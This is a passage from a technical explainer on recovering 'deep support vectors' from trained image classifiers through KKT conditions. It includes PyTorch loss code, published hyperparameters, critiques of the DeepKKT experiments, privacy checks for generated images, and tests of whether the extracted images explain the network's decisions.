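where $A$ is a random alteration such as a crop or a flip. $L_{\text{stat}}$ is the average absolute difference between the two sides of the stationarity equation, taken over all the weights. $L_{\text{primal}}$ is the cross-entropy of the candidates, with correctly classified ones counting as zero. The last two terms are the smoothness and norm penalties.

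To run it:

1. Load the trained network in test mode and freeze its weights.
2. For each class, start with one or more images of Gaussian noise, or with existing pictures. Give each image its label and a positive multiplier.
3. Compute $L_{\text{stat}}+\beta_1L_{\text{primal}}$ for the current images.
4. Alter the images at random, compute the same quantity for the altered copies, multiply it by 5 and add it.
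5. Add the smoothness and norm penalties.
6. Take a gradient step that lowers the total, changing the images and the multipliers.
7. Permanently discard any image whose multiplier has become negative. Return to step 3 until the images stop changing.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. In PyTorch it can look like this, with `params` as a list of the network's weights:

```python
def deepkkt_loss(net, params, x, y, lam, beta1):
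    scores = net(x)
    ce = F.cross_entropy(scores, y, reduction="none")
    grads = torch.autograd.grad((lam * ce).sum(), params, create_graph=True)
    mismatch = sum((p + g).abs().sum() for p, g in zip(params, grads))
    l_stat = mismatch / sum(p.numel() for p in params)
    wrong = scores.argmax(dim=1) != y
    return l_stat + beta1 * (ce * wrong).mean()
```

The fourth line computes the weighted sum of all the gradients in a single backward pass, without storing a gradient for each image. The option `create_graph=True` lets the code differentiate that sum with respect to the pixels.

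In their 2024 preprint, Lee and colleagues report that the computation took 15 minutes on a single GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card. Haim and colleagues' search took far longer, but the tasks differ because Lee and colleagues need only a few plausible images and don't have to copy any particular one.

### Published settings

Lee and colleagues publish settings for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they use the pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision. For CIFAR-10, they train a small convolutional network using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.005. The CIFAR-10 column gives their settings for dataset distillation, which means making a small set of synthetic images that can train a new network.

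| Setting | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, small network |
|---|---|---|
| Classification weight $\beta_1$ | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Smoothness weight $\beta_2$ | 40 | 0 |
| Norm weight $\beta_3$ | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Weight on altered copies | 5 | 5 |
| Translation | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Crop | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cutout (blanking a patch) | 0.15 | not used |
| Flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 0.01 | used, strength not given |

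The three loss weights are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the settings but $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ in the formula. The table is based on the assumption that the order is the same.

The preprint also gives values of 0.001 for images and 0.1 for multipliers, which appear to be step sizes. It describes starting the search at low resolution and enlarging the image partway through, which favours large coherent shapes over fine noise. Lee and colleagues increased the contrast of the published ImageNet pictures for display, which matters when comparing them with new results.

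The algorithm listing in the later NeurIPS version has errors that contradict the paper's text, so someone who copies it will not get the method described above.

| Part | Text | Later listing | Result of following the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | subtracts the gradient | adds the gradient | the total loss rises |
| Stationarity | loss gradients | class-score gradients | the sum has the wrong sign |
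| Distance | absolute, averaged over weights | squared, summed over weights | the published loss weights no longer suit it |
| Classification | zero once correct | cross-entropy for every image | confidence keeps rising |

Reversing the update alone does not fix the listing, which adds multiples of the score gradients to $\theta$ and measures the squared length of the result. In a homogeneous network of degree $k$, the derivative of this squared length with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $2\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta z_{y_i}=2kz_{y_i}$ when all the multipliers are zero. If the correct class has a positive score, descent therefore makes $\lambda_i$ negative, and the algorithm discards the image. The preprint's listing is a better starting point because it uses descent and loss gradients.

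ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so summing the absolute differences instead of averaging them multiplies the stationarity term by about 25 million relative to the other terms.

### How much of the picture comes from the KKT conditions?

The images from ResNet-50 look much better than any that Haim and colleagues recovered. However, the search also uses smoothness penalties and random alterations, which favour natural-looking pictures whatever the network's weights are, so the stationarity condition may not explain the improvement.

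In an ablation, Lee and colleagues generated images with the classification term alone and with the stationarity term alone. The classification term alone gave poor images with no meaningful content. They concluded that the stationarity and manifold terms move the search towards natural images.

This ablation is weak evidence about the effect of stationarity alone, because the classification-only run also leaves out the image priors. That run may also be an unfairly weak baseline. If the classification term switches off as soon as the network classifies the image correctly, as the text describes, a search that starts from noise can stop after a change too small to see, and the result would still look like noise.

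Other methods give some idea of what the priors can do. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) introduces DeepInversion, which also generates images from a trained classifier without its training data. It builds on an older approach that optimises an image for a chosen output, sometimes with penalties on the image, but doesn't constrain the network's intermediate layers. The resulting images lack the statistics of natural photographs and are easy to recognise as artificial. DeepInversion adds a constraint using the network's batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of their inputs during training. It adjusts the generated images until they produce similar means and variances. The images are good enough to transfer what one network has learned to another on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

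Smoothness and a class label alone were not enough to produce natural-looking images, so they probably don't explain the quality of the ResNet-50 images. But DeepInversion produces good images without any KKT conditions, so good images are not evidence that the KKT conditions hold.

The stationarity term could also help for a reason unrelated to support vectors. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on the inputs to that layer, so matching the gradients to the weights constrains the intermediate layers, which the older approach failed to do. This might improve the images even in networks such as ResNet-50, where batch normalisation leaves no reason to expect most layers to satisfy the equation. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

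Yu and Wang provide cleaner evidence that KKT conditions carry information about training data. Instead of optimising images one at a time, they train a generator, a network that turns random noise and a label into an input. A second network predicts the multipliers. They train both to satisfy the stationarity equation and the margin penalty, using a version of the theory that allows biases, skip connections and normalisation layers. In this version, the weighted sum of gradients equals the weights for one group of parameters and zero for the rest. (The sign in their printed stationarity equation is reversed, but the loss they minimise has it right.)

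The first experiment used 18 points on a circle, divided into three classes. The generator's samples clustered around the training points, with some noise. When the classifier was trained on only half of the points, its class regions extended well beyond the data, but the samples still gathered near the points used in training. Two-dimensional points have no smoothness prior, so the information about where the training points lay must have come from the classifier's weights.

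Yu and Wang's image results are harder to interpret. The classifiers were three-layer, fully connected networks with batch normalisation, one trained on 500 MNIST digits and others on 100 CelebA photographs of celebrities' faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The generators produced recognisable digits and faces, but Yu and Wang also penalised total variation, and the convolutional layers in a generator favour smooth images. Elbaz and colleagues' results with digits suggest that this effect can be large.

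For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set the smoothness and norm penalties to zero, so the images they generated don't depend on either penalty. In the distillation experiments, however, the search starts from real CIFAR-10 images or from pictures in another data set, and some of the generated images' natural appearance may come from those starting images.

The missing control is a run that removes the stationarity term but keeps the label, alterations, penalties, starting images and number of steps. It should use a cross-entropy loss that still applies after the classifier first gives the correct label, so that the optimization doesn't stop while the image is still noise. If the images are as good as those made with the stationarity term, the KKT conditions contribute nothing to their quality. A stricter control would keep the term but shuffle the target weights within each layer. This would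 preserve the computation and the weight values, but the equation would no longer describe the classifier.

Running DeepInversion on the same ResNet-50 would provide a useful benchmark. One could measure how often a separately trained classifier recognises the intended class in the generated images, instead of judging them by eye.

### When only the last layer is new

Many practical classifiers add a new final layer to a network that somebody else trained. Lee and colleagues tested this case by retraining only the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The earlier layers had not been trained on digits, and the resulting classifier labeled only 80% of its training images correctly. They present generated images as evidence that inversion still works, and suggest that the DeepKKT conditions can apply to a subset of the weights.

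The theory fits the last layer better than the whole of ResNet-50. With weight decay, the stationarity equation can hold exactly for that layer, even though the network misclassifies a fifth of the data.

The last layer can only constrain the features that the earlier layers compute, so the shape of a generated digit depends partly on the new layer, but its finer details may come from the old filters and the image priors. Lee and colleagues may succeed with a single linear layer, where Oz and colleagues struggled, because a plausible house number is an easier target than a particular training image.

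### Blending classes with soft labels

A soft label assigns an image partly to each of several classes. Lee and colleagues use labels of the form $(1-\delta)y_a+\delta y_b$, for example 40% balloon and 60% spaniel. Some of the resulting ImageNet pictures contain both objects, as with the balloon and the spaniel. Others merge the two, as when a blend of lobster and harp produced a harp made of lobster claws.

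The search can also start from a photograph and a new target class. In one case, it turned a yacht's sail into a scarf while keeping the structure of the original picture. Edits like this may be more useful for understanding a classifier than images made from noise, because the original and edited pictures can be compared directly.

The cross-entropy for the 40/60 label is lowest when the network's probabilities are also 0.4 and 0.6, where the spaniel's score is only $\ln1.5\approx0.41$ higher than the balloon's. With a 50/50 label, the target scores are equal, so an image that reached the target would lie on the decision boundary. Blends with different values of $\delta$ could therefore show how pictures change as they cross from one class to the other.

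These images are not support vectors, though. An ordinary classifier has no training examples with mixed labels, so its stationarity equation contains no such terms. There is also a conflict within the loss. The gradient for an image with a soft label is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_c(p_c-y_c)\,\nabla_\theta z_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y_c$ is its share of the label. When the probabilities match the label, this gradient is zero and the image contributes nothing to the sum that should equal the weights. The stationarity term can use the image only while its probabilities differ from the target.

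Lee and colleagues compare their search to a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. Each step of a guided diffusion model combines a direction towards more probable images with a direction towards the requested class. In their comparison, the stationarity term and the penalties correspond to the first direction, and the classification term corresponds to the second. The two updates have a similar form, but a diffusion model learns its first direction from a large set of images. Lee and colleagues don't show that the gradient of the stationarity term approximates that direction.

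### Privacy

Lee and colleagues make two claims about privacy that are hard to reconcile. They say that synthetic images protect private information, because devices such as phones can send them in place of users' photographs. They also write that because the method is based on model inversion, "it ensures safety and privacy". Elsewhere, they present the same images as evidence that the owners of deployed models can no longer assume that outsiders cannot infer their training data. In an appendix, they describe synthesis as reviving training data that lie near the boundary.

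The paper's conference checklist leaves the matter unresolved. In it, Lee and colleagues acknowledge concerns about the misuse of model inversion but mark the question about safeguards as not applicable.

They support their claim that the generated images copy nobody's data by visually comparing one generated image for each CIFAR-10 class with the training image that has the largest multiplier in that class. They say the pairs share features, but the generated images don't replicate specific samples. Ten training images are far too few to show this, since a generated image could closely match one of the other 49,990. Yu and Wang use a more suitable comparison, showing each generated image beside the most similar training image, although they consider a close match a success.

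How much a generated image reveals depends on the classifier. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of deer, so a generic deer reveals little about any one photograph. In a face-recognition system, each class may be one person, so even an image that copies no single photograph could reveal what that person looks like. If a class has only a few training examples, as with a rare disease, a generated image may also closely resemble one patient's scan.

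Before publishing generated images, someone with access to the training data should:

- Search the whole training set for near-copies of each image, allowing for flips, crops and changes of colour. SSIM can miss a copy that has merely shifted, so it is worth repeating the search with features from a separate network.
- Compare the matches with a baseline. Mix the training images with an equal number of unused images from the same source, and find the nearest neighbour of each generated image. Without memorisation, about half of the neighbours should be training images. For 100 independently generated images, 59 or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.
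- Look for faces, names, number plates, hospital labels and other identifying details, including in the background.
- Repeat the search from many starting points, if the weights are public too. Other people can run it as often as they like, so checking only the few images chosen for publication would understate the risk.

Someone who has only the weights can't run the first two checks, and should either ask the data's owner to run them or assume that the images may be private.

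Support vectors selected from the training set require more caution to publish than generated ones, because they are real training examples and tend to be atypical, which can make the people in them easier to identify. A blurred or generated substitute may be safer to publish, but it would need the same checks.

These tests can't prove that a set of images is safe, because a search may miss a resemblance that someone who knows the person would recognise. Differentially private training offers a stronger guarantee. It limits each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise, which bounds how much anyone can learn about one example from the model or from images generated with it. However, it must be applied during training and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

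## Checking that the extracted points are support vectors

A search for support vectors returns images even if the equations behind it don't hold for the network. Four checks can test the result: how much of the weight vector the images reproduce, how close they are to the decision boundary, whether retraining on them gives the same classifier, and whether quite different images also satisfy the same equations.

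### How much of the weights the points reproduce

A simple score for how closely a set of points satisfies the stationarity equation is

$$F=1-\frac{\|\theta-\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the margin gradient of point $i$, or its negative loss gradient in the DeepKKT version. $F$ is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if every multiplier is zero.

Lee and colleagues minimise a related distance but do not report how small it becomes, so their DSVs might account for 90% of a network's weights or 1%. No other paper seems to settle this.

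Even a high score is weak evidence without a baseline, because points that are not support vectors can also score high. In a homogeneous network, $\theta\cdot g_i=kq_i$ is positive for any correctly classified image, so any such image can reproduce some of the weights. In the earlier four-point example, the point $(3,2)$ is not a support vector, but with a multiplier of 0.19 it alone reproduces 96% of the squared length of $w$.

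Random training images are the right baseline for the selected DSVs. One draws the same number from each class, fits their multipliers with the same solver, computes $F$, and repeats this perhaps twenty times. If the random images usually score as well as the DSVs, the selection has failed.

Generated DSVs need a harder test, because the search has adjusted every pixel to improve the fit. Ten CIFAR-10 images contain 30,720 adjustable values, so they could fit better than random photographs even if training never brought the network near a KKT point. One solution is to run the search using only the equations for the weights of a random half of the hidden units in each layer, then compute $F$ on the other half without changing the images or multipliers. True support vectors satisfy both halves, while images that fit the first half only because they have enough free pixels should do much worse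 on the second.

Computing $F$ separately for each layer also helps. As explained earlier, the equation has little justification for layers followed by batch normalisation, and a good fit in the final layer could otherwise hide a poor fit in the others.

### How close the points are to the boundary

Lee and colleagues leave complementary slackness out of DeepKKT but argue that DSVs satisfy it anyway, because the DSVs' predictive entropy rises during the search. They take high entropy as a sign that an image is near the decision boundary.

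The classification term could produce this rise even without the stationarity term. Suppose the search starts from noise that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. The image has to cross the boundary, where entropy is high, to reach the intended class. Since the classification loss no longer applies once the network gives the right label, the image may stop just beyond the boundary.

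Entropy also depends on the scale of the scores. With two classes, an image with a margin of 2 has an entropy of 0.37. Doubling the last layer's weights and offsets raises the margin to 4 and lowers the entropy to 0.09, but the boundary stays where it was. Nor does entropy account for how quickly the scores change as the image changes. Near an image $x$, the distance to the boundary is roughly

$$\frac{q(x)}{\|\nabla_x q(x)\|}.$$

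Two images that both have a margin of 2 have identical entropies, but if their gradients have lengths 0.5 and 10, their estimated distances are 4 and 0.2.

Higher entropy is not always better, because an image with maximum entropy lies on the decision boundary itself instead of on the margin. The first check is therefore to measure each DSV's margin, which should be close to the smallest margins among the training images of its class. A DSV fails if its margin is typical of the class or far below that of every training image.

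To measure distance in the input space:

1. Choose a competing class $c$ and let $q_c(x)$ be the correct class's score minus the score of $c$.
2. Replace $x$ with $x-q_c\nabla_x q_c/\|\nabla_x q_c\|^2$, and repeat until $c$ has the higher score, overshooting slightly if necessary.
3. Search along the line between the original image and the final one for the point where the two scores tie.
4. Repeat for the other classes and keep the shortest distance.

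A single step gives the exact distance for a linear classifier, but for a network the result is only an upper bound, because a shorter path to the boundary may exist. Ordinary photographs are often very close to a boundary in pixel space, since tiny changes can fool many networks. A small distance is therefore not informative by itself, and it is better to rank each DSV's distance among those of real images of the same class.

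One experiment suggests that DSVs are not close to the decision boundary. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues mix a DSV into a real photograph so faintly that the result looks almost the same, yet the network assigns it to the DSV's class. They take this as evidence that DSVs are full of discriminative information. But for a linear classifier with no offset, the score of a mixture is the same mixture of the two scores, so a DSV that made up a fifth of the mixture would need a score more than four times as strong as the photograph's to change the class. A score that strong would suggest a large margin, although this is only suggestive because a network is not linear.

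### Retraining on the points

Retraining an SVM on only its support vectors leaves it unchanged, so the corresponding test for a network is to train a new one on only the DSVs.

In both versions of the paper, networks trained on selected DSVs are slightly more accurate than networks trained on random images. In the 2024 preprint, a network trained on one selected CIFAR-10 image per class reached 17.45% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for random images and 21.2% for herding, which picks images whose average features are close to the class average. In the later version, Lee and colleagues report 33.69% for ten selected images per class and 30.08% for ten random ones, each with a spread of about two points. Herding's higher accuracy suggests that typical images are more useful than unusual ones when the network is trained on only one image per class.

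The results for generated DSVs are more complicated. In *Practical Dataset Distillation Based on Deep Support Vectors*, Lee, Lee and Kwak (2024) started the search from noise or from real images. In the NeurIPS version of the main paper, Lee and colleagues started it from real CIFAR-10 images or from images in other data sets. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the generated DSVs.

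| Images per class | Distillation paper, from noise | Distillation paper, from real images | NeurIPS version, from other data sets | NeurIPS version, from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 16.68% | 21.68% | 22.69% |
| 3 | 23.98% | 27.95% | not reported | not reported |
| 10 | 24.88% | 36.39% | 30.35% | 37.90% |
| 50 | 23.68% | 47.01% | 39.35% | 53.56% |

Fifty DSVs per class made from noise are no more useful than one, although a larger set of support vectors should capture more of the boundary. Lee and colleagues suggest that DSVs are biased towards the boundary and so lack diversity. Accuracy improves with the number of images only when the search starts from existing pictures, so those pictures probably supply much of the variety.

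The search seems to improve the images. Ten random real CIFAR-10 images per class gave 30.08%, and DSVs made from ten real images per class gave 37.90%. If the networks were trained in the same way, the search added about eight points. Ten DSVs per class made from other data sets gave 30.35%, about the same as the random CIFAR-10 images.

**Comparisons with other distillation methods.** In the preprint, one generated DSV per class reaches 25.3%, while two distillation methods reach 27.3% and 28.3%. The NeurIPS version restricts the competing methods to a few real images. With 50 synthetic images per class made from 50 real ones, DSVs reach 53.56% and the best competitor, distribution matching, reaches 48.93%. Distribution matching makes synthetic images whose average features match those of real images. Given 500 real images per class, it reaches 60.59%.

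The restriction may be realistic for data that must stay on people's phones, the use Lee and colleagues have in mind. But it gives DSVs a large advantage, because their search also uses a network trained on all 50,000 images, while distribution matching uses only 500 images and no trained network. The comparison shows that the network's weights contain useful information about the rest of the data, which is much weaker than showing that DSVs are support vectors.

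The distillation paper gives the same 60.59%, with the same spread, for distribution matching with the entire training set, so one of the two labels is probably wrong. The two papers' results for 50 DSVs per class made from real images differ by 6.55 points, more than the 4.63-point lead over distribution matching. The papers used different optimisers to train the final networks, which may explain this difference.

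Combining the two methods gives the clearest evidence that DSVs add something. Lee and colleagues added the DeepKKT loss to their own implementation of distribution matching, and accuracy rose in all eleven settings they tried. With 50 synthetic images per class, accuracy rose from 48.05% to 51.12% using 50 real images per class, and from 56.34% to 57.62% using all the real images. But the added loss includes the classification term as well as the stationarity term, so they can't attribute the gain to the KKT equation alone.

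**Comparison with the original network.** Lee and colleagues do not report the overall test accuracy of the network from which they extracted the CIFAR-10 DSVs. Small convolutional networks of this kind usually reach about 85% when trained on the full training set. If theirs did, the best network retrained on DSVs is about 31 percentage points less accurate, so the two networks disagree on at least about 31% of test images.

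This check should measure how often the retrained network gives the same answer as the original, especially on images that the original gets wrong. Accuracy is the wrong measure because a retrained network could match the original's accuracy but make different mistakes. The natural ceiling is the agreement between two networks trained on all the data from different random seeds, and the natural floor is the original's agreement with a network trained on as many random images as there are extracted points.

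Good training images also need not be near the boundary. *Spanning Training Progress* (2024) compares random selection of CIFAR-10 images with selection by predictive entropy, which normally favours the most uncertain images. With 20% of the data, selection by entropy gives 80.77% accuracy and random selection gives 86.92%. With 10%, the figures are 63.65% and 76.71%. A set of true margin examples might therefore be worse for training than a random set, and a set that is better than random may contain few margin examples.

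### Why the right points can give a different network

As explained earlier, a network retrained on its true support vectors may still reach a different KKT point. In *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME*, however, Refael, Aides and colleagues (2025) claim that a homogeneous network trained only on its margin examples converges to the same classifier as one trained on all the data. They use this claim to justify a system for finding objects in aerial photographs, in which a person labels a few images thought to be near the boundary and the system trains a small classifier on them.

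Refael and colleagues are right that the original weights still satisfy the KKT conditions after the deletion, but their proof of the converse has a gap. It requires every KKT point of the smaller problem to classify the deleted examples correctly with a margin of at least 1. They infer this from the deleted constraints being slack at the original solution, but a network's problem can have many solutions, and a constraint that is slack at one may be violated at another.

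A network with four weights provides a counterexample. Let

$$f(x)=u_1v_1x_1+u_2v_2x_2,$$

which is homogeneous of degree 2. The training set has a positive example at $(1,1)$ and negative examples at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. Training starts at $u_1=v_1=0.1$ and $u_2=v_2=0.2$ and follows gradient flow on the exponential loss. The table shows where it ends up, after rescaling the weights so that the smallest margin on the training set is 1.

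| Training set | $u_1v_1$ | $u_2v_2$ | Margin of $(1,1)$ | Margin of $(-1,-1)$ | Margin of $(-3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three points | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Without $(-3,1)$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |

In the first row, $(-3,1)$ is well on the correct side and has a multiplier of zero, so by the KKT conditions it is not a support vector. But if we delete it and train again from the same starting weights, the new network misclassifies it. The starting network also misclassifies it, and correcting this mistake early in training makes $u_1v_1$ grow faster than $u_2v_2$. Later its loss becomes negligible and its multiplier goes to zero, but its effect on the other weights remains, even though the final KKT conditions don't show it.

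Retraining from the original initial weights, if they are available, therefore removes one source of variation but not all of them. (FLAME itself is less exposed to the problem than its lemma suggests, because its default classifier is an SVM.)

### Other data sets that satisfy the same equations

A set of points may pass the other checks, with an excellent fit and margins at exactly the right level, and still look nothing like the training data. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equations behind Haim and colleagues' search can have infinitely many solutions, some arbitrarily far from every training example.

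The four-point SVM already shows how. Its support vector $(1,1)$ has a multiplier of 0.25. Replace it with $(3,-1)$ and $(0,2)$, with multipliers of $1/12$ and $1/6$. Then

$$\tfrac1{12}(3,-1)+\tfrac16(0,2)=(0.25,0.25)=0.25\cdot(1,1),$$

so the sum that makes up $w$ is unchanged. The multipliers still add up to 0.25, and both new points have a margin of exactly 1. All four KKT conditions hold for the altered data set. Someone who knew only $w$ and $b$ could not tell which positive points the SVM had been trained on. In ordinary use this ambiguity doesn't matter, because the SVM's support vectors are chosen from a known training set.

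For ReLU networks, the argument depends on which hidden units are on. As long as an input moves without switching any unit on or off, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights changes linearly with the input. This allows two operations:

- **Splitting.** Replace $x$ with $x+\alpha\nu$ and $x-\beta\nu$, where $\nu$ is any direction and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. Give the first point the multiplier $\lambda\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the second $\lambda\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The two shifts cancel in the weighted sum.
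- **Merging.** Replace two points that have the same label and switch on the same units with their average, weighted by their multipliers. Give the average the sum of the two multipliers.

Neither operation changes the right-hand side of the stationarity equation. Splitting only has to keep the same units on and the same predicted class.

In one common case, points that satisfy the equations can be arbitrarily far from the training examples. Suppose that the training examples of a two-layer network do not span the input space, so that some direction $\nu$ is perpendicular to all of them. At a KKT point, stationarity makes each hidden unit's input weights a combination of training examples, so these weights are also perpendicular to $\nu$. Moving an input any distance along $\nu$ therefore has no effect on any hidden unit. Refael and colleagues conclude that for any distance $r$, some set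 of points satisfies the equations, lies entirely on the margin, and has every point more than $r$ from every training example. Because these points are all on the margin, knowing its value would not help to rule them out.

The assumption is often realistic. Any data set with fewer examples than input dimensions satisfies it, and so does MNIST, where some pixels near the edges are always black.

Many larger data sets span the space but are nearly flat in some direction. Let $\nu$ be a direction of length 1 in which no example extends further than $\gamma$ from the origin, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the stationarity equation. Refael and colleagues show that one can split a point $x$ by at least

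$$\min_j\frac{|w_j\cdot x+b_j|}{\varepsilon+\gamma|v_j|\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

in each direction, provided that the class stays the same. Here $w_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the input weights, bias and output weight of hidden unit $j$. The numerator measures how far the unit is from switching. (Their version for exact KKT points leaves out $|v_j|$, which the derivation requires.)

The bound grows as $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ shrink, so flatter data and more thorough training leave more room for false solutions. This is a problem for extraction methods, which need enough training for the equation to hold. Someone who knows how closely the original data satisfy complementary slackness can rule out some splits, because moving a point may change its margin. Another theorem bounds this change, which is small when $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ are small.

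The theorems show that false solutions exist, but a search might still tend to find the true one. To test this, Refael and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. They labelled each point by the sign of its first coordinate and trained for 500,000 passes, until the loss was $10^{-7}$. They then ran Haim and colleagues' search without a prior, starting the candidates on spheres of different radii. The five best candidates ended up further from the training data when the starting radius was further from 1, but the final search loss was always between 330 and 332, so the loss alone could not identify the better runs.

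Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether 330 is a good fit. Because it is not zero, these runs did not reach the exact alternative solutions in the theorems, but they do show that the search can stop at quite different points with almost the same loss. Refael and colleagues also cite experiments by Runkel and colleagues (2024), who found that the result of reconstruction depends heavily on its starting point and can be a plausible image that was never in the training set.

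A second experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a constant added to every pixel. With a shift of 0.5, the recovered images vaguely resembled a few training images and looked like averages of several, as merging would predict. With a shift of 5, recovery failed completely. I would put less weight on this result. The researchers adjusted the first-layer biases of Haim and colleagues' network so that it gave the same outputs on the shifted images as it had on the originals, instead of training on the shifted images. They argue that this is equivalent to retraining, but the margin problem penalises biases along with the other weights, so training on shifted data generally leads to a different network. The adjusted network need not satisfy the stationarity equation for the shifted images, which could partly explain why recovery failed.

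The circle experiment, in which Haim and colleagues recovered all 20 training points without a prior term, is consistent with this. The theorem about unlimited splitting does not apply because those points span the plane. The many hidden units also divide the plane into small regions, so a point cannot move far without switching a unit. Neighbouring points cannot merge because their labels alternate. Images in thousands of dimensions are much less constrained.

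### What this means for an explanation

Even with false solutions, the weighted sum of the gradients is correct, so the complete set of points and multipliers still describes the classifier's weights. But false solutions can mislead a person who interprets the features of a single image. If a search has moved an image along a direction that the network ignores, the image can contain a conspicuous pattern that has no effect on any prediction. In the SVM example, somebody who saw only the false support vector $(3,-1)$ might conclude that a negative second coordinate is a sign of the positive class, although that coordinate's weight is $+0.5$.

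DeepKKT's use of loss gradients does not rule out splits along directions that the network ignores. Such a split leaves the network's output unchanged, so the factor that converts margin gradients to loss gradients does not change either. DeepKKT's relaxed conditions also accept points away from the margin, so they allow more solutions than the original KKT conditions.

Prior knowledge can rule out many of these solutions. Refael and colleagues deliberately leave priors out of their analysis, so their theorems do not show that a search with good priors is ambiguous. Even the permitted range of pixel values rules out the unlimited splits along pixels that are always black in MNIST. Splitting moves two copies of an image in opposite directions, so one copy would need negative brightness at those pixels. A preference for smooth images removes many other solutions, and starting from real photographs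 keeps the search near realistic ones.

However, a prior may itself supply the features that a person sees in the result. If the search starts from a photograph of a deer with antlers, antlers in the result may be left over from that photograph. The check therefore includes repeating the search with different priors. A feature is more trustworthy if it appears under different smoothness penalties and when the search starts both from noise and from photographs that lack it.

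### Testing stability across seeds

The random seed that sets where the search starts and the seed used to train the network both matter, and it is best to vary them separately.

For a single network, one can run the search twenty times from different starting images and discard any run whose fit is clearly worse than the rest. People who do not know the hypothesis can then record whether a feature, such as antlers, is present in each result. If all twenty have it, we can say with 95% confidence that the procedure produces the feature at least 86% of the time. If only half do, the equations and priors do not determine the feature, and relying on a single picture would have been misleading. The starting images should differ in brightness, contrast and random noise, since the sphere experiment shows that runs with similar starts could share an error.

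The next step is to train several networks on the same data with different seeds and repeat the search on each. Features that appear for every network may come from the training data or the priors, so those that appear consistently for only one network are more likely to be particular to it. One can compare the images using a separately trained network, which avoids having to choose features in advance. Images from repeated searches on one network should resemble each other more than they resemble images from the other networks. If they don't, the search isn't revealing what distinguishes one network from another.

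## Reading a decision rule from the points and testing it

As the deer and moose example showed, a feature can appear in every support vector of a class and still have no effect on the classifier. To get a decision rule from the images, someone has to decide what they have in common and then check whether the network's predictions depend on it. The published work is much stronger on the first step than on the second.

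### Antlers, ears and facial dots

Lee and colleagues looked at the DSVs from their CIFAR-10 network and named one feature for each of three classes. The deer have antlers, the cats have pointed triangular ears, and the dogs have three dots on the face, presumably two eyes and a nose.

They then edited pictures to test whether these features mattered. When they erased a deer's antlers, the network became less confident that it was a deer, and when they made its ears pointed, the network classified it as a cat. Smoothing a cat's ears lowered the network's confidence in "cat". Adding antlers to the cat then changed the answer to "deer", and adding three facial dots changed it to "dog".

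The main text describes hand edits to one deer picture and one cat picture, plus a flower image that the DSV search altered. Lee and colleagues describe no control edits, such as erasing something else of the same size. Erasing antlers from a 32 by 32 pixel image fills a good part of the picture with made-up background, which alone might lower the network's confidence. They also don't describe having people list the features they see without knowing the hypothesis, so it isn't clear whether someone who wasn't expecting antlers would have picked them out.

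Antlers are the most plausible of the three features, since no other CIFAR-10 class has them. The facial dots are a less plausible rule for dogs, because cats also have two eyes and a nose. The spacing or contrast of the dots might differ between the two animals, but "three dots" does not specify either.

An appendix contains more edits, made by the search itself, which starts from pictures in CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, and changes each one towards a CIFAR-10 class. Pictures edited towards "deer" gain antlers, those edited towards "dog" gain facial dots, and those edited towards "cat" gain pointed triangles. Lee and colleagues count this as support for their three rules. It shows that the features don't depend on starting from noise, but it isn't independent evidence, because the same kind of search produced the original DSVs. The search can also change every pixel, so the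 antlers may not be what changed the prediction. A simple test could compare the network's predictions after pasting only the antlers from the edited picture into the original and, separately, pasting in everything except the antlers.

Lee and colleagues also argue that this network would be a poor choice for telling deer from horses in winter photographs where the deer have no antlers. They infer this from the generated images, but one could test it on ordinary photographs of female deer, which in most species never grow antlers.

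### The mixing test

In the preprint's version of the mixing test described earlier, Lee and colleagues scaled a deer DSV to only 1% of the norm of a dog picture (the picture's length as a vector of pixel values) and added it to the picture. The network classified the result as a deer.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If a typical value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1% of the norm, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.005, or about 1.3 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Even if the whole change fell on the 5% of the picture that antlers might cover, each value there would move by less than 6 steps, which is too little for anyone to see antlers on the dog.

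This makes it harder to believe that antlers explain the DSV's effect. Erasing clearly visible antlers from a deer picture only lowered the network's confidence, but adding a DSV too faint to see to a dog picture changed the network's answer from "dog" to "deer". By the linear calculation used earlier, the DSV would have to favour "deer" about a hundred times as strongly as the dog picture favours "dog" when scaled to the same norm as that picture.

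An invented linear classifier shows how something invisible can have such a large effect. It has 3,000 pixels as inputs, and each has a weight of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. If a pattern shifts every pixel by 0.005 in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

$$3000\times0.1\times0.005=1.5,$$

although the picture looks the same. Now draw an antler that darkens 150 pixels by 0.5, which anyone can see. If all the weights under the antler are negative, the score rises by 7.5. If half are negative and half positive, the score doesn't change at all. A generated picture that contained both the antler and the faint pattern would look like an antlered deer in either case, so a person could not tell from looking whether the antler counted for everything or nothing.

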